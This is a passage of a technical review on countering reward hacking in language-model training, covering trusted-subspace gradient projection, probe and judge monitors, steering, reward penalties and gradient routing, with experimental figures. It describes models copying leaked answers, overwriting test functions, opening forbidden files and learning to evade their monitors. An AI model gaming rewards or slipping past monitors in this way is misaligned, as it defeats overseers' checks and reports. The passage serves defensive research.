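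*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from gradients. It reports that the safety gradient lies in a low-rank subspace, meaning a few directions account for most of it, while the gradient for useful tasks spans many more. It also reports that the two gradients conflict and that a single example is enough to locate the safety direction. Yi and colleagues' results partly agree, since 10 trusted examples gave almost as much protection as 200. However, Yi and colleagues found no conflict on purely benign data, where the cosine between the two gradients was 0.02.

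A low-rank safety gradient is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings, because a few directions can contain most of the safety gradient and still matter for other tasks. Gradients from different refusals may also be similar simply because refusals tend to resemble one another. To show that safety has a separate subspace, researchers would have to find that removing it changes safety much more than other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues ran a removal experiment and found no such difference.

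### What automated researchers chose

Projection is one of many ways to change a model's behaviour, and better training data is another. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a large search over such methods from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could choose both the training method and the data, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

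Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56 per cent trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning and 28 per cent mainly with preference optimization. Some 24 per cent added activation steering to the main training. Against jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. The study does not mention gradient projection. To preserve capability, 63 per cent of the methods used a KL penalty or mixed in ordinary instruction data. The best methods still lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, although each drop was within the margin of error. Instruction following was the ability that projection protected best in Sun and colleagues' tests, but nobody has compared projection with these methods on the same task.

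One experiment on sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B compared changes in the training objective with changes in the data. It combined several benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5 |
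| The same, plus a KL term for self-distillation | 18.7 |
| Any method | 26.4 |

In self-distillation, a model learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself. Letting methods construct better data did not improve results, but the KL term improved them a lot. With no restrictions, 74 per cent of the methods used steering, typically to push a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then train the original to imitate it. The best method worked this way, so the finished model did not need steering when it was used.

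The study attributes the last 7.7 points chiefly to steering, but the unrestricted agents could use other techniques too. Each row comes from a single run. In a separate test of the agents' working conditions on the same task, results varied more between repeated runs than between conditions, which mostly differed by 3 to 12 points. The benefit of steering is therefore uncertain, while the larger gain from self-distillation is somewhat better supported. The comparison covers only the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

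Better data helped much more in another part of the study. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training, and could change only the data. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used roughly 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. No agent tried steering or a new training objective on that model, so the study doesn't show whether either would have worked better.

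## Keeping reinforcement-learning updates inside a trusted subspace

SafeGrad and related methods remove the part of an update that conflicts with a goal the developer can specify, such as refusing harmful requests. Reward hacking is harder to guard against this way because the developer may not know beforehand what the hack will be. Deng and colleagues therefore estimate which directions of weight change belong to honest learning, keep the part of each later gradient that lies along them, and discard the rest. This doesn't require a description of the hack, but it does require data that doesn't contain it.

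### From clean data to a projection

The method begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. Deng and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to the change that this warm-up makes in each weight matrix, and keep the $K$ output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values $\sigma_i$ as the columns of a matrix $U$. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient $G$ of that weight matrix with

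$$G^{\parallel} = U \Lambda U^{\top} G, \qquad \Lambda = \text{diag}(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_K}.$$

Suppose the warm-up changed a small matrix by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The only trusted output direction is $(1, 0)$. If reinforcement learning later produces the gradient on the left, projection with $K = 1$ leaves the matrix on the right:

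$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{\parallel} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second row wrote along $(0, 1)$, so the projection removes it, whether it would have taught the model a hack or a useful skill. The first row survives even though it responds to the input $(1, 0)$ and the warm-up learned to respond to $(0.6, 0.8)$. This is because the method restricts only the output directions an update can write to, not the inputs it responds to. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training can still adjust 4,096 numbers when $K = 1$.

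With more than one direction, the operation also shrinks the part it keeps. If the warm-up had singular values of 3 along $(1, 0)$ and 1 along $(0, 1)$, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the 2 and 3 in $G$ would become 1.5 and 0.75. An exact projection would leave $G$ unchanged, because these two directions span the whole space. With $K = 10$ directions, the average weight is only 0.1.

The Adam optimiser largely cancels a uniform reduction in the size of the gradient, but its steps can leave the trusted subspace even when the gradient has been projected onto it. The same problem can arise in concept ablation. Deng and colleagues don't name their optimiser or say whether they project the final step as well as the gradient.

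### How far hacking runs turn

The case for the method rests on a comparison between clean training and training that led to hacking. Deng and colleagues took the leading output direction of the total weight change at steps 20 and 80 and measured the cosine between the two. In the clean run, the cosine averaged about 0.8 across layers for nearly every type of weight matrix. In the hacking run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the cosine fell below 0.1. Comparing the five leading directions together gave the same pattern, with slightly lower values for both runs.

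Cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to angles of about 37 and 53 degrees, so the direction of honest training also changes considerably within 60 steps. A subspace fixed at the start will exclude some of what clean training would have learned later. Deng and colleagues mention positive results from updating the trusted directions during training, but give no figures.

The comparison also doesn't show that a change of direction precedes or causes hacking. Ordinary training in the main experiment reaches a high proxy reward by about step 50, so steps 20 and 80 probably fall before and after the switch to hacking. The direction might change just as much in a model that switched from one honest way of solving problems to another.

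### Mathematics problems with leaked answers

The test environment comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), which placed the correct answer in front of each mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. A model can earn the reward by copying the number, often after plausible-looking reasoning. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 such problems and held out 1,498. The proxy reward measures success with the loophole in place, and the true reward measures success in an evaluation without it.

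They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for solutions where small weight changes do little harm. All runs used the same small KL penalty. The table gives the true reward.

| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
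| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, $K = 1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, $K = 5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, $K = 10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Evaluation noise could explain the differences between values of $K$, but the difference after two epochs is far too large for that. If each of the 1,498 problems is marked right or wrong, every score has a standard error of about 0.013, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The peaks are also the highest points of noisy curves, so a curve that fluctuates more tends to have a higher peak.

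A flat score near 0.51 could mean that the model kept learning honestly or that it hardly learned at all. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found the second outcome on coding tasks, where a strong KL penalty suppressed hacking but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. Deng and colleagues' table has no score from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the constrained models gained. They also don't say whether their runs continued from the warmed-up weights, which would have given those runs an advantage over the baselines. Comparing them with ordinary reinforcement learning after the same warm-up would show how much of any gain came from the warm-up.

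### Gradient regularization

One of the baselines also works without a description of the hack. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a penalty on the size of the gradient. If $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\phi$ the model's weights, training maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2.$$

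The gradient-regularization penalty favours flat optima, where small changes in the weights barely change the reward. The reasoning is that similar answers should deserve similar rewards, so a proxy that scores two similar answers very differently must be wrong about at least one. The formal argument assumes continuous actions, while a language model chooses among separate tokens. The experiments still support the method. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics with another language model as the judge. Accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent after training without a penalty, but rose to 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with gradient regularization.

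On the leaked answers, gradient regularization only slowed the collapse. A likely reason is that copying the ID number is a flat optimum. The leaked number is always right, so once the model copies it reliably, small changes in the weights barely affect the reward and the penalty has little effect. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a flat but wrong optimum, although they had not observed one. They also tuned the penalty strength for each model. Deng and colleagues don't report doing so for this baseline, so a different setting might have delayed the collapse longer.

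### What happens with longer training

Ordinary training brought the proxy reward to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. With $K = 5$ or $K = 10$, the model did not start reward hacking until about step 200. With $K = 1$, it still had not started when the run ended at step 400.

The table stops just before runs with larger values of $K$ start to fail. Each step appears to use 2,048 answers (eight for each of 256 problems), so an epoch takes about 95 steps and two epochs end near step 190. The good scores in the last column are compatible with a collapse soon afterwards. For $K = 5$ and $K = 10$, the evidence supports a delay in hacking of about a factor of four. For $K = 1$, the delay is at least a factor of eight, and only a longer run could show whether hacking eventually appears.

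Part of the delay might come from smaller steps. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied a tiny transformer that learns single-digit multiplication from a scoring program that accepts certain wrong answers. When each such answer was accepted on only one problem, hacking became rarer than in the starting model in all ten runs at each of the three lowest learning rates, and more common in all ten at each of the two highest. Discarding most of a gradient can also reduce the step size, so trusted-direction projection needs to be compared with projection onto $K$ random directions at matched step sizes. Deng and colleagues did not run this control. But smaller steps can't easily explain why $K = 10$ failed sooner than $K = 1$, because the weights $\alpha_i$ shrink the gradient more when $K$ is larger. The extra directions probably made the hack easier to learn.

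### Hacks that use trusted directions

Nothing in the algebra prevents a hack from fitting inside the subspace. In the small example, suppose the second input entry carries the leaked answer. A gradient of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

teaches the matrix to respond to the leak and write the result along $(1, 0)$. It passes through the projection unchanged. Copying an answer and working it out both end with the model stating a number, so the two could plausibly share output directions in a real model as well.

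Deng and colleagues didn't examine how their models came to hack. The models could have learned the hack through changes along the trusted directions, through optimiser steps that left the subspace, or through changes to weights that the projection didn't cover. Measuring how much of the weight change lay outside the subspace when hacking began would help distinguish these cases. If none of it did, and the projection covered every trained weight, the models must have learned the hack along the trusted directions.

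A larger $K$ leaves more directions in which an update could increase hacking. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) analyses a related problem by assuming that the gradient towards hacking is equally likely to point in any direction within the permitted subspace. The largest increase in hacking from a small step of fixed length then grows roughly with the square root of the subspace's dimension, so $K = 10$ would allow about 3.2 times as much as $K = 1$. But real hacks depend more on some directions than others, so including one harmful direction could matter more than including nine harmless ones.

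Deng and colleagues tested only the leaked answers, on one model. Another loophole, also built by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, would test this further. Its scoring program accepts any negative number, and some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign before the answer. This hack changes what the model writes and doesn't require reading a leaked number, so restricting output directions might affect it differently.

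### What the clean data have to supply

The clean data provide information that the training record and its scores lack. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no correction based only on that record and those scores can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct answers. Suppose the scoring program accepts answers A and B, but only one is correct. The record is the same whichever it is, so the correction makes the same update in both cases. An update that makes A less likely reduces hacking if A is the hack, but reduces correct answers if B is. The proof covers gradient regularization and KL penalties to a fixed model, although either may still work on a particular task.

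Clean examples can avoid this limit because they contain information about correctness that the scores lack. But if the warm-up examples contained the same disguised answers, the warm-up could put the directions used for copying into the trusted subspace, and the projection would then favour the hack.

Moya and colleagues obtain the missing information by labelling some accepted answers as correct or hacked. They compute the gradient $h$ of the probability of the labelled hacks, remove its component along the reward gradient, and add a step against what remains. If $\hat g$ is the reward gradient scaled to length one, the added step is

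$$u = -\lambda\,\big(h - (\hat g \cdot h)\,\hat g\big).$$

To first order, this step leaves the proxy reward unchanged and shifts probability from hacks to correct answers. In one task, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits, but the scoring program checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the program accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With the step and labels on a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2 per cent were correct. This is better than merely delaying the hack, but unlike Deng and colleagues' method, it requires someone who can recognise the hack when it appears.

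Deng and colleagues' choice of supervised training for the warm-up is also open to question. They cite Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), who in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* kept only the component of each weight change with the largest singular value. After rescaling, this component recovered about 99 per cent of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, needed more directions and changed the weights far more. The leading directions of a supervised warm-up may therefore differ from those that clean reinforcement learning would use. Deng and colleagues could check this by comparing the warm-up directions with those of their clean run. They also don't report how much clean data they used or how the results vary with that amount.

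### Skills outside the subspace

If reinforcement learning would normally teach the model to check its answers, but the clean data contain only worked solutions, the model may learn to check only as far as the trusted directions allow. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a small $K$ limits adaptation, but they tested the model only on the kind of mathematics it was trained on.

Restricting updates to a few directions does not necessarily hurt learning. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), Qwen 3 8B learned hard mathematics about equally well with LoRA adapters of various low ranks, but performance declined at rank 64 and collapsed at rank 128 and above. However, those adapters could learn which directions to use, whereas a trusted subspace fixes the output directions before reinforcement learning begins.

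Other abilities can decline even when mathematical ability does not. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, kept only the leading component of the weight change in five trained models, as Cai and colleagues had done. Knowledge and safety scores fell in all four models trained only by reinforcement learning, and instruction-following scores fell in three of them. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 77.4 to 73.2 on a safety benchmark.

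The instruction-tuned version of that Qwen model scored 78.3 without the reasoning training, so missing improvements don't explain the whole loss. Ye and colleagues rescaled the leading component to the size of the whole update, which may have caused some of the damage. Trusted-direction projection doesn't rescale anything, so its effect may be smaller. But it does confine learning to a few output directions, and a developer who measured only mathematics would miss any harm to refusals or general knowledge.

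## Using a hacking direction during reinforcement learning

A developer who has examples of a hack can extract a hacking direction from them and use it during reinforcement learning in one of two ways. Steering moves the activations away from the direction while the model writes its attempts. Scoring measures the activations' component along the direction, without changing them, and lowers the reward of attempts with a high component.

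Most experiments of this kind use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model make several attempts at each problem and compares them. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose that fifteen of sixteen attempts fail and earn 0.5, and that one hacks the tests and earns 3.5. The hack's advantage is nearly 4, so a rare hack can spread quickly on problems that the model can't solve.

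### Penalties in the overwrite-tests environment

Wong, Engels and Nanda used these rewards in *Steering RL Training*, the experiment described earlier in which Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the function that tests its code. After training, it hacked in 79 per cent of its answers, and in another 14 per cent it overwrote the function even though its solution was correct.

They compared two ways of using a monitor, meaning anything that flags suspected hacks. A penalty subtracts 3 from a flagged answer's reward, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. Screening drops flagged answers from the update.

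One of their monitors was a linear probe, a logistic regression on the activations at layer 34. Its weights define a hacking direction. The original model hardly ever hacks, so they took hacking answers from models that had already learned to hack, and recorded the original model's activations on those answers. A developer who uses this method therefore has to let some models learn the hack first.

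With the probe penalty, none of three runs learned to hack, and no run contained more than three hacks among its 51,200 answers, even though the probe classified only 80 per cent of answers correctly during training. The monitor with 90 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier used the true labels with 10 per cent flipped at random. With its penalty, one of three runs learned to hack, and hacking averaged 15 per cent across the runs. The difference could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that the probe was the better monitor.

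The two accuracy figures also describe different errors. Since the probe's runs contained almost no hacks, nearly all its mistakes must have been innocent answers that it flagged, about one in five. The random errors, by contrast, let a tenth of the hacks through. To see when hacking still pays, let $q$ be the share of hacks that a monitor catches, $f$ the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags, and $p$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. The expected rewards are

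$$R_{\text{hack}} = 3.5 - 3q, \qquad R_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3p - 3f,$$

so hacking pays better when $p < 1 - q + f$. With 90 per cent accuracy on both kinds of answer, that happens on any problem the model solves less than 20 per cent of the time.

This arithmetic doesn't explain the probe's success, because frequent false alarms also make honest attempts less rewarding. Wong, Engels and Nanda suggest, but did not test, that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking. If the innocent answers it flagged resembled hacks, the penalty would have discouraged the model from exploring answers close to hacks, which random false alarms can't do.

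Screening was less reliable than penalties. Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20 per cent in four screened runs and one penalised run. Screening failed in one of three runs with the probe and in two of three with a language model as judge. When a monitor removes most of a batch, the few hacks it misses dominate the update. At the same monitor accuracy, however, screening lowered coding performance by about 2 percentage points less than penalties did.

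### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

*Steering RL Training* also tested inoculation prompting. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that its only objective was to pass the evaluation tests. In a second, they asked it to exploit any loopholes it saw, and in a third, they described this loophole exactly. They used the prompts alone or in combination.

Some runs ended with little hacking, while in others the model learned the hack almost completely. Combining the first and third prompts protected best but also reduced coding performance the most. This fits the idea that inoculation works by making the unwanted answers likely in advance, since a model that almost never finds the loophole may need a description of it. However, a developer who can describe the loophole could usually close it instead.

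Anthropic had better results with inoculation in its own reinforcement learning, but it measured whether reward hacking led to broader misalignment, not whether the model still hacked without the prompt, so the two findings are compatible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), which covers the coding environment and a medical one, also lists variability between runs as a main difficulty.

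### Ten runs instead of three

Wong, Engels and Nanda later repeated the coding experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per setting and 400 steps. The model learned to hack in most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty. Coding performance after training with the probe was slightly below the original model's.

The new probe was a small neural network rather than a single direction, and the researchers trained it on data from outside the coding environment. When they instead trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment, it suppressed hacking again, both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. The December probe had also been trained on examples of the loophole it was guarding against, which probably explains much of its success. However, according to the paper's appendix, the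 later in-domain test used easier problems, which reduce hacking by themselves. On the easiest set, the model learned to hack in only 60 per cent of runs without a monitor, compared with 100 per cent on the hardest.

A heavier penalty suppressed more hacking but could also make the model give almost only wrong answers. This happened in 40 per cent of runs when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had twice the usual weight. Low weights did not stop the hacking at all.

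The researchers then combined easier problems, a lower threshold for flagging, and screening instead of a penalty. In the medical environment, where the model can earn partial reward through flattery, this combination lowered the probe-monitored model's hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and reduced performance by 1.2 points. In a third environment, where the model pads biographies with invented facts, it lowered hacking by only 9 points. The biography probe had caught 68 per cent of the hacks in its training data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The direction or network that a developer prepares beforehand can therefore miss most of the hacks the model learns.

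### Failed hacks, retreat and return

Wu and Tang (2026) directly compared steering with scoring in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, on similar programming problems with the same loophole and rewards. Hacking developed in the same three phases in all five runs of each model.

In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the test function but still failed, because they wrote real checks that their own solutions couldn't pass. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the function, but with print statements that checked nothing, and hacking became their main behaviour.

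Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. To test this, they capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Successful hacking began sooner when the cap was lower. When the problems were easier, Phi kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase, but the weaker Llama still reached it. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which hacking is most advantageous on problems the model seldom solves.

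To find a hacking direction, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than code. Each pair contrasted a shortcut with honest work, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything versus resolving the underlying problem. They took the difference of means over 60 pairs as a "shortcut" direction and checked it on the other 20. During training, scores along this direction rose with the hacking rate. Scores along directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the hacking rate less closely.

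### Steering attempts or changing their rewards

For steering, Wu and Tang removed any positive component along the shortcut direction while the model generated its attempts. This caps the component at 0, as Meek and colleagues did with a finished model.

For scoring, they developed a method called Advantage Modification. They standardise each attempt's shortcut score within its group, so that $z_i$ is its distance above the group's average in standard deviations, and penalise only attempts with a positive $z_i$. If they also rewarded low scores, the model could gain by lowering its score instead of solving the problem. The penalty has an additive and a multiplicative version:

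$$r_i' = r_i - \alpha\max(z_i, 0), \qquad r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\,\mathbf 1[z_i > 0]\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the last factor is 1 for attempts with above-average scores and 0 for the rest. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the new rewards. The table gives hack rates with the loophole open and the share of problems solved with it closed, both as percentages. The main comparison uses $\alpha = 2$.

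| Training | Phi, hacked | Phi, solved | Llama, hacked | Llama, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no defence | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Steering during generation | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Additive penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No loophole, no defence | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

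The multiplicative penalty did best in both models. It reduced hacking from 79.0 to 18.1 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2 to 16.0 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Wu and Tang say it works better than steering because it becomes part of the training signal. Steering, they argue, acts only while the model generates, so training can still change the weights in ways that bypass the blocked direction.

They give the same explanation for the judge's weaker result, but it doesn't fit, because the judge's penalty also changes the reward. A simpler explanation for the difference is that steering doesn't change the reward, so a hack that gets past the steering still earns 3.5 and training reinforces it. Steering may cause a further problem if it stops before the test, as it appears to. Subtracting a trait during supervised fine-tuning left some models with more of it afterwards, and suppressing a shortcut during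 reinforcement learning could have a similar effect.

The additive penalty reduced hacking only slightly more than steering did and left Phi solving fewer problems, so the table doesn't show that scoring always beats steering. Wu and Tang say that the multiplicative penalty works because it reduces high rewards the most, whereas the additive one subtracts the same amount whatever the attempt earned. The strength of the penalty also matters. For a hack with $z_i = 1$ and a reward of 3.5, the multiplicative penalty leaves about −1.6, while the additive penalty leaves 1.5, which is still more than an honest failure earns.

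At $\alpha = 2$, the multiplicative factor is negative for every attempt with an above-average score, so it reverses the reward instead of reducing it. At $\alpha = 1$, the same hack would keep about 0.9, and Phi's hack rate was 84.0 per cent. A fairer comparison would match the penalties by how much reward they remove from hacks.

The reversal should also punish correct solutions that happen to score above average. However, when Wu and Tang trained Phi without the loophole, it solved almost as many problems with the multiplicative penalty (15.0 per cent) as without it (15.2 per cent). Their description of the score may be inaccurate. They write that they read the activations at the last token of the prompt, but all attempts at a problem share the same prompt, so every $z_i$ would be zero and the penalty would never apply. They presumably read some part of the answer instead. Other groups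 would have trouble reproducing the method until this is clarified.

### A direction from other tasks

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, include a random-direction control, which Wu and Tang's comparison lacks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game where it combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range containing the target, while the exact value is in a file the model is not allowed to open.

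They scored each attempt by its highest component along a hacking direction at any token, standardised the scores within the group, and subtracted a multiple of each standardised score from that attempt's reward. Unlike Wu and Tang's penalty, this also raises the reward of attempts with below-average scores. One version of the direction came from a probe trained on the original model's permitted and prohibited actions. Another was the difference between the means for correct and hacked solutions to unrelated software tasks.

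Without a defence, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates. With either hacking direction, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates and eventually solved 96 to 98 per cent of problems without it. A random direction gave the same result as no defence, so the benefit depends on the direction. Dropping attempts that opened the file prevented the hack in only one of three runs.

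That last figure may overstate honest ability. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could learn this pattern instead of searching for it. The researchers count such a solution as honest because it doesn't involve the prohibited file. The penalty removed the shortcut that the direction represented but did not discourage this one.

The improvement also carried over to a task on which the models had not trained, chess puzzles with a prohibited answer file. The original model opened the file in 30 per cent of episodes and solved 26 per cent honestly. After ordinary training on the arithmetic game, it opened the file in 99 per cent. After training with a hacking direction, it opened the file in at most 0.4 per cent and solved 48 to 71 per cent honestly. The 71 per cent result came from training in which a separate, frozen model scored the attempts. According to the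 paper, this was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its size may account for some of the gain.

### Steering the prompt or the response

A developer who steers activations has to choose which tokens to steer. In a transformer, each response token draws on the prompt's activations, so steering only the prompt changes the task information that reaches the response without directly changing the response's own activations.

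*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) reports that steering prompt activations gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than steering response activations. Moving prompt activations from one model to another could also transfer or reduce hacking. Much of the tendency to hack therefore seems to be present before the model starts its answer.

The paper turns this into a defence that needs no hacking direction. During reinforcement learning, it adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the prompt's tokens close to the original model's, but doesn't constrain the response. Across three tasks, hack rates stayed under 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under standard training, and accuracy was at least as good. An ordinary KL penalty on the responses can also suppress hacking, but in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* a strong one also prevented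 most learning. A penalty on the prompt may avoid this if the model can improve its solutions without changing how it represents the task.

The thesis *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, described earlier, found no such advantage to steering at the prompt. It used a different model, different tasks and a different form of steering, so the better place to steer may depend on the hack. The prompt would contain little sign of a hack that the model invents halfway through a long task.

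### Learning to satisfy the monitor

A model trained against a monitor may learn to evade the monitor instead of giving up the behaviour, since either improves the reward. In the December experiments, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during runs in which hacking broke out and changed little in most others, but there were too few runs with hacking for a firm conclusion.

The ten-run experiments provide better evidence. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy and random errors worked at least as well as real probes and judges that were equally or more accurate. A model can learn the pattern in a real monitor's errors, but random errors have no pattern to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work. After a model had trained against one judge, three other judges also became much less accurate on its answers, so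 a second monitor isn't necessarily an independent check.

Activations can shift away from a probe even when the probe only affects the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found this in the seven new runs with the in-domain probe. Hacking remained suppressed in those runs, so a low hack rate doesn't show that the probe still works. With screening, the activations did not shift, but some models still learned hacks that the probe missed.

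Wu and Tang extracted their shortcut direction again after training and concluded that it remained valid, because its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99. But they used the same general sentences both times, so the result shows only that the model still represents those sentences the same way. The hacks that survived the penalty could have had low shortcut scores.

Fel and colleagues compared two methods. One used the score only as a reward, and the other also let its gradient change the activations directly. Both prevented the hack. After 150 updates, they tested the original probe on a fixed set of attempts. With the direct gradient, its accuracy had fallen from 98 to 57 per cent, which is close to guessing, but it was still 87 to 90 per cent in the other versions. A new linear probe reached 97 to 98 per cent in every case, so the information was still in the activations.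 However, training the new probe required labelled examples of the hack, which a developer may not have for a hack that the first probe missed.

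## Sending unwanted updates to a part that can be deleted

When a monitor's verdicts change the reward, a model can get more reward by learning the hacks that the monitor misses. Gradient routing uses the same verdicts without changing the reward. The model may learn the unwanted behaviour, but gradient routing sends the updates that produce that behaviour to one part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

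### Masks and absorption

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. In its simplest form, the developer divides the trainable weights into a part to keep, $\theta_K$, and a part to delete, $\theta_D$. Each training example $i$ has a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if someone has labelled the example as bad and 0 otherwise. With learning rate $\eta$, the updates are

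$$\theta_K \leftarrow \theta_K - \eta\sum_i (1-m_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_K}\mathcal L_i, \qquad \theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D - \eta\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_D}\mathcal L_i.$$

Both parts contribute to the model's output on every example, but labelled bad examples change only $\theta_D$. After training, the developer sets $\theta_D$ to zero.

If the labels were complete, the developer could simply leave out the bad examples, so routing is useful only if it also handles bad examples that have no label. Those examples update both parts of the model. Cloud and colleagues argue that the deletable part absorbs what the model learns from them, because labelled examples build features there that also help predict similar unlabelled ones. These features already reduce the error on the unlabelled examples, so training is less likely to build them elsewhere.

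Suppose predicting some bad text takes one unit of a feature, and each part of the model supplies the product of two weights, one that detects the feature and one that writes the output. Training on labelled examples has raised both weights to 0.9 in the deletable part, while both are 0.1 in the kept part. Together the parts supply 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so only 0.18 remains to be learned from unlabelled examples. The gradient for each weight is also proportional to the other weight in its pair, so it is nine times as large in the deletable part. When the total reaches 1, the kept part supplies about 0.012. If the developer had dropped the labelled examples instead, the kept part would have learned the whole unit from the unlabelled ones.

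Cloud and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed them. Adding a number to the entry steered the model towards writing about California. The researchers chose this direction before training and trained the model to represent the concept there, whereas the methods described so far have to find a direction that training has already produced.

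### How many labels can be missing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption more directly in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The deletable part held one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer. They switched this part off during training on some of the English text, so the model learned to work without it.

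They then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories and compared the routed models with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model was trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens, but after deletion it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of 0.7 per cent. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although the models tested had only 8 to 64 million parameters.

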